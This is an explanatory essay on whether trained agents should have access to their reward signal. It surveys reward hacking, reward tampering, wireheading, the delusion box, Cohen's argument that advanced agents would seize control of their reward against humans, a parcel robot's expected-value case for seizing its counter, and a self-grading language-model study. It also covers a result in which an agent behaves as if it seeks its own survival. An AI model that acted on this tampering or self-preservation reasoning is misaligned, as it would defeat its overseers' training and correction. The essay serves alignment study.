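# Should a trained agent have introspective access to its own reward signal?

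## What a reward signal is and what access to it could mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward signal, that scores what it has just done. Engineers use reward signals to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models. Animal brains appear to learn from a similar signal, carried in part by the chemical messenger dopamine.

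An agent can have different kinds of access to its reward, the number that shapes it in training. Its designers may give it the reward as an input. It may learn to predict the reward, or infer from its surroundings what earns it. It may also detect an internal state that tracks the reward, as people perhaps do, which is introspective access in the strict sense. Training shapes the agent even if it has no access to the reward.

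These differences matter because a trained agent might interfere with its reward signal, stimulate it directly or pursue it for its own sake, and access could plausibly make any of these more likely. It is not obvious that it does. Hiding the signal might keep an agent from wanting it, but a capable agent might still infer it from the habits that training strengthens and from its surroundings, such as a test suite, a camera or a supervisor who checks the work. The agent might then pursue its guess as hard as it would have pursued the real signal. Making progress on this question requires tracing the reward signal through the system to see which parts read it.

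### Reinforcement learning in outline

A warehouse robot might be trained to take parcels from a belt and drop each one in the bin for its postcode. A counter on the far wall goes up by one whenever a parcel lands in the right bin, and the training software reads the robot's score from the counter over a cable. The robot has wheels, so it can stay at the belt and sort or drive over to the counter.

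At each moment the robot is in some state s, the description of the situation available to it, such as camera images and joint angles. The policy, written π, is the trained part of the robot, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action a. The action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r, here 1 for a correctly sorted parcel and 0 otherwise. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce this process to three signals: the agent's choices (the actions), the information on which it bases them (the states), and, separate from that information, the rewards that define its goal.

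The agent should do well over time, and a single step says little about that. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its current policy. Because V isn't known in advance, many systems learn an estimate of it, and the component that holds this estimate is called the critic.

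Learning runs on surprise. After each step the training program computes the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the robot's current state, V(s), at 4. The robot sorts a parcel, receives a reward of r = 1 and moves to a state with an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, δ = 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5, so the result was better than the critic's estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of δ to V(s), raising it from 4 to 4.15. If the critic's estimate had matched the result exactly, δ would have been zero and nothing would have changed, however large the reward.

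### Where the number goes

The same δ trains the policy. In advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm that Murphy sets out line by line, the program gives the state to the policy and draws an action from the probabilities that come back. The environment returns the next state and the reward. The program then computes δ, adjusts the critic, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ. For the first step of an episode the adjustment is

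θ ← θ + η δ ∇log π(a|s)

The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The step size η and the size of δ scale how far they move, and the sign of δ determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. Suppose the robot can either sort or drive to the counter, and each option has one adjustable parameter and a probability of 50%. If the robot sorts, δ is 1.5 and η is 0.1, the update raises the probability of sorting to about 54%.

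The reward enters that calculation once, inside δ. It does not appear in π(a|s), whose only input is the state. The robot becomes slightly more likely to sort its next parcel, but its inputs don't include the point it scored. The essay *Models don't get reward* compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. The analogy is loose, because gradient updates change one network gradually rather than selecting among many. The essay is still right that a standard policy does not receive reward as an input, though some architectures do.

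Much of the confusion on this subject comes from the word "agent". In textbooks, the agent that receives a reward is the whole learning system, including the training code, but people who worry about what a deployed agent wants usually mean the policy. The learning system can receive a reward without the policy ever receiving it.

The reward can even depend on facts that the policy never receives. *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017) describes a model that learned to ask questions about a picture so that a second model, the guesser, could pick out a chosen object. The reward was 1 if the guesser found the right object and 0 otherwise. Computing it required knowing the target, which was not part of the questioner's state. REINFORCE, an older relative of the algorithm above, could still train the questioner.

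Knowing about the reward is also different from controlling it. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent by convention, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. They add that an agent often knows a good deal about how its rewards are computed, so the boundary marks the limit of its control, not of its knowledge. The parcel robot breaks the convention because its counter is a box on a wall that it can drive to. Access to the signal gives an agent knowledge, but tampering requires both some kind of knowledge and a way to affect the reward.

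### Four routes of access

Observed access is the simplest to build. The designers give the policy the reward as an input. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) did this with a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from step to step. In each episode of the simplest task, the network had 100 trials to choose between a new pair of slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. On each trial it received its last action, the last reward and the trial number. The training algorithm separately received the same reward and used it to adjust the network's weights over 20,000 episodes. The researchers then froze the weights. The network still adapted to new pairs of arms, doing better than two well-known hand-designed methods but worse than the mathematically optimal one. When the researchers removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance.

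The network used the reward input as evidence. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that the activity of such networks acts as a belief state, a running estimate of which task the agent is facing, and several small experiments support this. If a parcel robot with this input accidentally bumped the counter and the number jumped, it could respond within the same shift, with no further training, whereas a robot without the input would need a weight update before the accident affected its behavior.

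With modelled access, the agent contains a learned predictor of its reward. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing program with such a predictor. MuZero turns past observations into an internal state. For each move it considers, it predicts the reward and the next internal state, and it repeats this to look several moves ahead. It runs 800 such simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. The predictor is trained to match the true reward, which is not an input to the network. With this learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi.

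A predictor of reward is only as good as the experience it learned from. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, stresses that an agent of this type cannot put hypothetical questions to the true reward function and learns about it only by seeing it in action. So the parcel robot may be confident but quite mistaken about what would happen if it pressed the counter's buttons. Planning makes such mistakes worse, because a planner carries out whichever plan its model scores highest. *The Tail and the Judge* (2026), a thesis on reinforcement learning, treats this as one of the basic ways in which selection fails, since the judge may be wrong about the very cases that matter.

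Inferred access is harder to identify, since the agent gets no number and has no component built to predict one. A robot might notice that supervisors care about the counter, or read the maintenance manual. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this. Two small language models were trained to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward; in another the reward was the true score and the grade had no effect. On summarisation, by the end of training, Llama-3.1-8B graded itself about 0.92 above its accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) where the grade counted, and about 0.55 above where it did not. The prompts were identical in both conditions, so the difference must have come through the weights. This is inference only in a weak sense at best, because training selected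 the inflated grades and nothing in the set-up required the model to form a belief about how its reward worked. A model that reads the grading code and reasons about what will pass would be a much clearer case.

Introspective access means that the agent can detect and report its own internal states that track reward or value. People are the most obvious candidates for having it, although Byrnes suspects that felt pleasure has a complicated relationship with the signal that trains the brain. The formalism doesn't rule it out for machines. Sutton and Barto allow states to be entirely mental, and one of their examples, the state of having just been surprised, is close to a reading of δ. Some of the architecture it would need is already common. Murphy notes that engineers often build the policy and critic as one network with two outputs, as in the Amago method, so whatever the network computes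 to estimate value is also available to the part that chooses actions. It takes separate evidence to show that a system reports this information.

### Exact, noisy, coarse, delayed or absent

Each route can give better or worse access. If the parcel robot has a display that repeats the counter's reading after every parcel, its access is exact. If the display is smudged and some digits are illegible, its access is noisy. A lamp that turns green above 500 parcels a day gives coarse access, and a printout on Friday gives delayed access. With none of these, observed access is absent, though the robot may still model or infer its score.

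*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives a formal model of rewards that an agent sees only some of the time. In its monitored Markov decision processes, the environment produces a reward r, and a monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable". The paper's example is a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. It receives the reward whether or not it sees it, so the best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button. But an agent that starts with optimistic value estimates, a standard way to encourage exploration, goes to the near coin, sees nothing that would correct its estimates, and keeps going back.

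An unseen reward therefore differs from a reward of zero, because seeing a zero gives the agent information. In the extreme case, the agent can never observe the reward, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) labels this situation hopeless. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a middle case in which the agent can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty.

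In all this work the agent is the whole learner, so when the monitor hides a reward, the update loses it too. The parcel robot's update still receives the reward when the display is missing, because the cable to the training software still works. Noise can also enter in two places. If r is the true score, the training code may receive r + ε₁ while the agent sees r + ε₂. A counter that skips parcels at random contributes to ε₁ and changes what the robot learns. Because the update is linear in r, errors that average zero and are unrelated to the action don't change the average update, but they make individual updates more erratic. A smudged display contributes to ε₂, which changes the information the robot acts on but not the scoring.

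When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, the training algorithm still used the exact reward, but the network no longer received it. In other designs, the agent's own model supplies the reward used for training. DreamerV3, as *DiffDreamer* (2026) describes it, trains its policy and critic entirely on imagined episodes with predicted rewards. An error in the model's reward prediction is therefore also an error in the training signal.

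### Hacking, tampering, wireheading and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is earning high reward through an unintended solution while the scoring process stays intact. Africa and Ting cite the example of a robotic gripper that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The parcel robot would be reward hacking if it repeatedly carried one correctly sorted parcel back to the belt and sorted it again, with the counter still working as built.

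Reward tampering means changing the process that computes, records or delivers the reward. For example, the robot might open the counter and set it to 9,999, or change the rule so that every bin counts as the right one.

An agent wireheads when it directly drives its own reward signal high, whatever happens in the world. The name goes back to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. The rats hadn't tampered with anything, because the experimenters had installed the apparatus, and much the same was true of the models that graded themselves. The parcel robot would probably have to tamper, such as by feeding pulses into the cable. Usage varies, and Africa and Ting count wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. They also point out that the remedies differ, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate. A better-designed score helps with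 the parcel that goes round twice, but not with a robot that can reach the cable.

Reward-seeking is choosing actions because of beliefs about what will be rewarded. This motive is compatible with good work. If one robot sorts parcels out of an acquired habit and another sorts them because it expects the counter to go up, the two may be indistinguishable until the counter breaks or somebody leaves its cover open. Whether ordinary training produces robots of the second kind is disputed, and Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known case against the idea. A reward-seeker doesn't need to have seen its reward signal, only to have a belief, right or wrong, about what is rewarded.

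## Ideal agents that receive reward as an observation

AIXI, a mathematical model introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, is the clearest example of a reward-seeker. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power that seeks reward by definition. Real learners fall short of this ideal in ways that may change the goals they develop. But AIXI's equations specify exactly what the agent's goal is and what it observes, so researchers can change either one and work out what the agent would do.

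### AIXI

AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates its world. It considers every program q that would have produced its observations so far, given its actions, and weights each by 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. Each new observation rules out the programs that predicted something else.

To choose an action, AIXI looks several steps ahead using the programs that remain. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define the value of a history h (the record of all observations and actions so far) in a way that amounts to

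v(h) = w·u(h) + max_a Σ_o ρ(o|ha) v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history, w is a weight that depends on how far ahead the moment is, and ρ(o|ha) is the probability of observing o after taking action a. No computer could do this calculation in full, but it shows what an ideal agent would do.

Each observation consists of a reward r between 0 and 1 and everything else the agent perceives. For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward, so the agent has exact observed access. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains this design: an agent with a built-in goal can pursue only that goal, whereas an agent that maximises a reward signal will work towards whatever produces the reward. The drawback is that everything the agent cares about arrives through an input.

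### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They split the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a small program for the box to run. The box applies that program to whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing.

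They gave the box to four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. The reinforcement-learning agent, which is the AIXI type, programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It needn't even be sure that the box exists. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ the reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Honest work is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that it would earn full marks in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

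P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is about 67%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%, because the agent has less to gain.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward input. It gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached some goal, halved for each step of delay. It uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If three fake observations are enough and the real task takes ten steps, it will do this once it gives the box a probability above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next input, so it uses the box to make its inputs completely predictable.

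Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. Its goal is to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, and observations it wrote itself give it no information about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal version of this agent would not consistently use the box.

Two of the three agents that cheat never receive a reward, so hiding the reward from an agent doesn't prevent cheating if its goal is still about its inputs. The reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only one number and can still see the world, but the other two must replace their observations, so they no longer see it.

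An agent with a guaranteed reward would not necessarily be idle. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can read and rewrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the code either stays intact or is replaced by a program that always sets the delusion box's output to zero. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Most of their argument is informal, and the survival result covers only this special case.

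In a small simulation in *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) placed a simplified Bayesian relative of AIXI in a grid containing a reward dispenser and a tile that let the agent modify itself. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the tile came within that range, then went straight to the tile instead. After that, every observation carried the maximum reward, so the agent had no further reason to do anything useful.

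### Utility over a world model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that the problem is what the agent's utility function measures. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes agents whose utility depends on their model of the environment and which choose not to delude themselves. Hibbard uses himself as an example, saying he doesn't become a meth addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

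Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof of a similar claim. They split the state of the world into an inner state š, such as the position of the pieces on a chess board, and a delusion d, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If utility depends only on š, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(š|a) u(š)

where B(š|a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to š. The delusion has dropped out of the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain from it. A parcel robot of this kind would care about parcels in bins, and a rigged counter would be just another fact about the building.

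A world model isn't enough, though, because the counter is also part of the world. A designer or a learning process could produce a utility function over the model that depends on the counter's reading. Everitt and Hutter construct such a function and show that an agent with it would favor self-delusion. Hibbard also accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that agents without one have more basic problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

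### The message and what it refers to

Hibbard's solution works if the utility function already refers to the right thing. An agent that learns its goal from a reward signal has to work out what the signal represents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can show the agent that the signal represents what we intended. When people send a large reward because something in the world is good, the agent may conclude that the good thing was that the reward was sent.

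Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent could model the reward as the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or as the number the camera sees, which he calls the proximal model. Both models fit the agent's entire past equally well until someone holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. An agent that runs this test will learn to care about the number the camera sees, and the best way to maximise that number is to make sure nobody can ever interfere with the camera.

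In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, including about when information is worth its cost.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the proximal model.
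4. Testing the two models against each other costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions are enough for the agent to test the signal and start wanting to control it. The last two are about whether an agent that wants control would succeed against human opposition. Cohen thinks its success would end in everyone's death.

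The sharpest dispute is over whether the agent would think about its reward at all. Critics who side with Alex Turner say it might earn a lot of reward without ever trying to. Cohen grants that this could happen in chess, where trying to win is enough. His counterexample is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use early rewards to learn what each game rewards and then act on that, which Cohen regards as deliberately optimising reward. Having found that this strategy works in new games, the agent should at least consider it elsewhere.

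In the video games the agent sees its reward while it plays, so the example fits observed access best. It shows that such an agent has to use reward as evidence of success, but not that the agent must want the reward when reward and success differ. The recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained also used its reward input to work out which slot machine paid best, and the experiment didn't distinguish a preference for good machines from a preference for high reward readings.

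Cohen gives exceptions to several of the other assumptions. An agent that has only seen chess boards would probably have a strong bias towards "reward comes from winning", because the alternative requires it to imagine a planet, a computer and a memory cell. He expects this protection to disappear in agents that do economically useful work, since they already need to model cameras and computers. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards may find that a test isn't worth the time, and an agent that has stopped learning can't benefit from one. Cohen has also designed an agent that shares a sealed room with its human operator for each episode, which may give good theoretical grounds for thinking it can't interfere.

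The assumption of rational planning could also fail, as it does for a theoretical agent that Cohen designed. In estimates deliberately favorable to optimists, he gives a 40% chance that the assumption fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid the problem. It could fail, for example, if developers keep the agent close to a policy that imitates people, as they already do with language models. But *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that this restraint becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the imitative policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

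### The parcel robot's bet

Suppose the parcel robot has never seen its counter but knows that it has one. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that sorting parcels is what matters, and that the counter reading is what matters. Sorting a parcel is worth 1 under either hypothesis, because an accurate counter goes up when a parcel lands in the right bin. Seizing the counter is worth 100 if the reading is what matters and nothing if sorting is.

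| Action | If sorted parcels count | If the reading counts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seize the counter | 0 | 100 | 50 |

So the robot seizes the counter, even though it has never seen the signal. It would do the same at any credence above 1% in the second hypothesis, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Hiding the display doesn't change this, because the calculation uses no reading from it.

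Now suppose the robot has a display that shows the reward it receives. It tests what the reward depends on by raising the counter by one without sorting a parcel. If only sorted parcels count, the display should show no reward. But the training software reads the counter, so a reward appears. The robot's credence that reward depends on the counter reading rises to 100%, and the expected value of seizing the counter rises from 50 to 100.

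The test makes little difference for this robot, which was going to seize the counter anyway. With the test, the robot can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, because it would go back to sorting if no reward appeared. That is only 0.5, or half a parcel, more than it could expect without the test.

It matters much more to a robot that starts with a credence of 0.5%. Without a test, seizing the counter is worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so the robot sorts. With a free test, it can expect 0.005 × 100 + 0.995 × 1 = 1.495, so it runs the test, sees the reward and seizes the counter. The display therefore leads a robot to tamper when its suspicion about the counter would otherwise be too weak to act on. A robot without a display could still learn the same fact another way, such as by reading the maintenance manual.

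Two features of the example are questionable. The first is the figure of 100. It makes sense if both hypotheses are about the same quantity, the reward that will arrive, because a robot can push a counter up faster than it can sort parcels. If they are instead about what is worth having, it isn't clear how to compare a point on the counter with a parcel in a bin. If we rescale the values so that the best action is worth 1 on each hypothesis, sorting is worth 0.505 on average and seizing the counter 0.5, so the robot chooses to sort.

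The test refutes the parcel hypothesis only if the robot assumes that its reward is always accurate. A robot might instead believe that sorted parcels are what matter and that the counter measures them, sometimes wrongly. It would then expect a nudged counter to produce a reward on either hypothesis, so it would learn nothing from the test. The robot with a credence of 0.5% that the counter is what matters would go on sorting. But the robot with a credence of 50% would still seize the counter, so treating reward as evidence isn't enough to make an agent safe.

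### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter reach the same conclusion formally. In their value reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise an unknown utility function and uses the reward to learn what that function is. It has a prior C(u) over candidate functions and discards any that are inconsistent with the reward it observes. Without further constraints, this agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser, because after observing reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidates that assign s a utility of exactly r. If the agent can control the observed reward, it can therefore control its own estimate of the state's utility.

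In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the second function fits a report of 1 in a lost position, so the agent becomes certain that losing is worth +1.

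To block this, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent makes two predictions about each state it might reach: B(r|s), the probability that its sensor will report reward r, and C(r|s), the probability that the state really is worth r given its beliefs about utility. It may take an action only if the two agree for every reward and every state the action might lead to. With a rigged sensor, the agent is certain of a report of 1 in the lost position but gives only a 1/3 chance that the position is worth 1, so the constraint rules the plan out. The value of the remaining actions simplifies to

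V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

and on this formula losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards that actually arrive. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

An advantage of this constraint is that nobody has to list the forbidden forms of tampering. In a toy test with 20 states and four sensor settings, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most parameter settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor reported the true reward.

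But the proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The agent's two sets of beliefs must also agree whenever its sensors are accurate, and to ensure this the designers had to supply two states that they knew were free of delusion. And direct wireheading may still be a problem if the candidate functions include one that assigns value to the reading itself. Such a function fits every reward the agent could observe, so only a low prior can limit its influence.

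Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses a different design, the observation-utility agent, which builds on work by Daniel Dewey. An ordinary reward maximiser predicts what its scoring system will output in each possible future, whereas an observation-utility agent scores those futures with its current scoring system. If the parcel robot imagines a future in which the counter reads 9,999 but the parcels are still on the belt, it scores that future at zero, because its current scoring system is based on the parcels. The robot can foresee that a modified scoring system would give a higher score, but this is no reason for it to make the change.

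The scoring rule may include uncertainty about what people want, which lets the agent learn. But *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the risk returns if the agent scores actions by the utility function it expects to have later, because people supply the updates and the agent can influence people.

Demski calls the problem that this design solves the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem is giving the agent the right scoring rule. For example, an agent might be taught to build bridges from examples that people have labelled. Even if it learns a concept that applies to its world model, "what people labelled as a bridge" will always fit the examples at least as well as "a bridge". Adding examples of fake bridges can't help, because ruling out the first concept would require an example labelled both positive and negative.

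Cohen describes a similar difficulty with rewards. If people press a button to mark a reward as mistaken, the agent can conclude that what counts is the camera's reading whenever nobody is pressing the button. He leaves open whether enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to take seriously. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the agent's hypotheses directly, using imaginary worlds that contain bridges but nobody to label them. The agent would then have to explain its concepts in terms people can understand, which is itself a hard problem.

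In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) defends the evidence view as an account of natural minds. He compares reward signals to the signals from the retina that we use to judge distance. Reward signals inform the mind about a hidden quantity that it tries to maximise, which he calls basic value. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know where it came from. His convergence result assumes that the signal is right on average. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sugar, the learner won't converge on the truth.

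### Rewards that the agent never perceives

All of these designs still give the agent a signal to learn from. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy considers agents that can't perceive their reward at all. People often act for outcomes they will never see. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but she may never find out whether it worked.

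In some problems of this kind, the agent can never learn which action is better. For example, one of two actions might always earn a reward and the other never does, while everything the agent can observe is the same either way. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effects.

Kosoy's solution is to define rewards over what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies how likely the agent would be to see each possible series of observations under every course of action it might take. Two situations count as different only if the agent could distinguish them by some experiment, at least statistically. The reward must vary continuously with the instrumental state, and the reward of a 50/50 mixture of two states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for any such reward, there is an experiment that is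 certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

The experiment may damage what the agent is trying to achieve. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips works levers on the outside of a closed box to shape the metal inside. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so makes the machinery thrash about and ruins whatever the agent has made. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and value paperclips that it can't see.

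Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, which is how much the agent loses compared with one that knew the true environment from the start. The agent alternates between ordinary work and experiments that estimate the reward. The proof assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, that it can't make irreversible mistakes, and that the experiments take a limited time on average. An agent that can see its state may still not know the reward. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may see every ball clearly and still need to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

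An agent like this can pursue a reward that it rarely or never perceives, so withholding the signal doesn't stop it from having a goal. Its goal also gives it some protection against the delusion box. The parcel robot gains nothing by playing itself a video of full bins as long as it could stop the video and check the real bins, because being able to check makes the video and the full bins different instrumental states. But if the robot could build a fake that nothing it did afterwards would expose, the fake and the full bins would be the same instrumental state, and the robot would have to value them equally.

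## What hiding the signal does to the incentive to tamper

The parcel robot decided to seize its counter without ever seeing a reading from it, but this is one example with convenient numbers. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to see how far the result generalises. These diagrams show what an agent knows when it chooses and how its choice can lead to reward.

### Drawing the parcel robot's choice

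Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the agent's decision as a square, the reward it maximises as a diamond and everything else as circles. Arrows connect these nodes. For a single choice by the parcel robot, three routes matter:

- decision → bins → reward
- decision → counter's rule → reward
- previous reward ⇢ decision

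A solid arrow means that one thing can change the next. The robot can change what is in the bins by sorting a parcel. It can also drive over and change the counter's rule for turning parcels into points. Either change can affect the reward.

The dotted arrow is an information link. It means the robot knows its previous reward when it decides, because the display shows it. Removing the display erases the dotted arrow but leaves both solid routes to the reward.

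### Worth knowing and worth controlling

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves two tests for diagrams with one decision, one for finding the variables that could be worth knowing and another for finding those that could be worth controlling.

A variable has value of information if the agent could earn more by observing it before deciding. We can test for this in a causal diagram by adding a dotted arrow from the variable to the decision, then tracing every other route between the variable and the reward, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable the agent already knows usually blocks any route through it. The exception is a variable where two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the route unless the agent knows that variable or one of its effects. If every route is blocked, the original variable is not worth observing. The test covers only variables that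 the decision can't affect, because the agent can't observe the result of a decision before making it.

The previous reward passes this test if the robot is unsure how the counter works. The old rule helped produce that reward and will help produce the next one unless someone changes it, so the previous reward is evidence about the next. If the robot can see the bins and has read the counter's manual, it learns nothing more from the display.

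An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain reward by using its decision to influence that variable. In the graph, there must be a path of forward-pointing arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Suppose the robot's best choice is to rig the counter, which earns 9,999 points. If the robot made the same choice but the counter ended up as it would have if the robot had stayed at the belt, the reward would fall to 0. The whole difference comes through the counter, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on it.

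These diagrams have no loops, so an arrow into a decision can't be part of a path that leads away from it. In a diagram with one decision, hiding information therefore can't remove the path that a control incentive needs. With several decisions, a reading that arrives between two actions also gives the robot a reason to interfere now so that it learns something useful for later, as when it nudged the counter to see what would happen. Hiding the display removes that reason, but the direct path from the action through the counter to the reward remains.

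Hiding information works well for a different problem, stopping a model from responding to a variable such as race. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university's model uses applicants' high school, which depends partly on their race, to predict their grades. Any optimal predictor will respond to race through the high school. If the designers remove the high school from the model's inputs, this incentive disappears, because it requires a path from race *into* the decision.

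It also matters whether the agent can influence a variable, not just whether it would like to. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) contrasts control incentives with an older measure, the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable. The parcel robot might pay the wizard a lot to rig a counter locked in another building, but if it can't reach the counter, it has no control incentive. Locking the counter away therefore removes the arrow from the robot's actions to the counter, but hiding the display does not.

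In these tests, a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path only makes one possible. If the counter always gives the maximum reward, for example, the robot has no reason to rig it. The tests also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and they work only if whoever draws the diagram knows what causes what. A robot that doesn't know its counter can be rigged won't plan to rig it, even if the path exists.

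### Rocks and diamonds

The 2021 paper on reward tampering illustrates the problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular tile. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects them. But an optimal reward maximiser sets both θs to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it gets 2 per step, whereas the correct settings would give it 1 − 1 = 0.

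This agent has modelled access and doesn't need to see any actual rewards. In Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code, its inputs are the current state and a model that predicts future rewards.

The agent might also leave the reward function alone and tamper with its inputs, as in a milder version of the delusion box. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function both receive input from only four nearby squares. The agent can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to the input from one of these squares, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

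Here, hiding the signal could strengthen the incentive to tamper. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent loses useful information when it covers the lens. If they have separate cameras, the agent can feed the reward function false input and still see where it is going, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that its net incentive to tamper is stronger. For example, if a designer gave the parcel counter its own sealed camera so that the robot never saw what the counter sees, the robot could hang a picture in front of that camera without blocking its own view.

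### Scoring the future by today's rule

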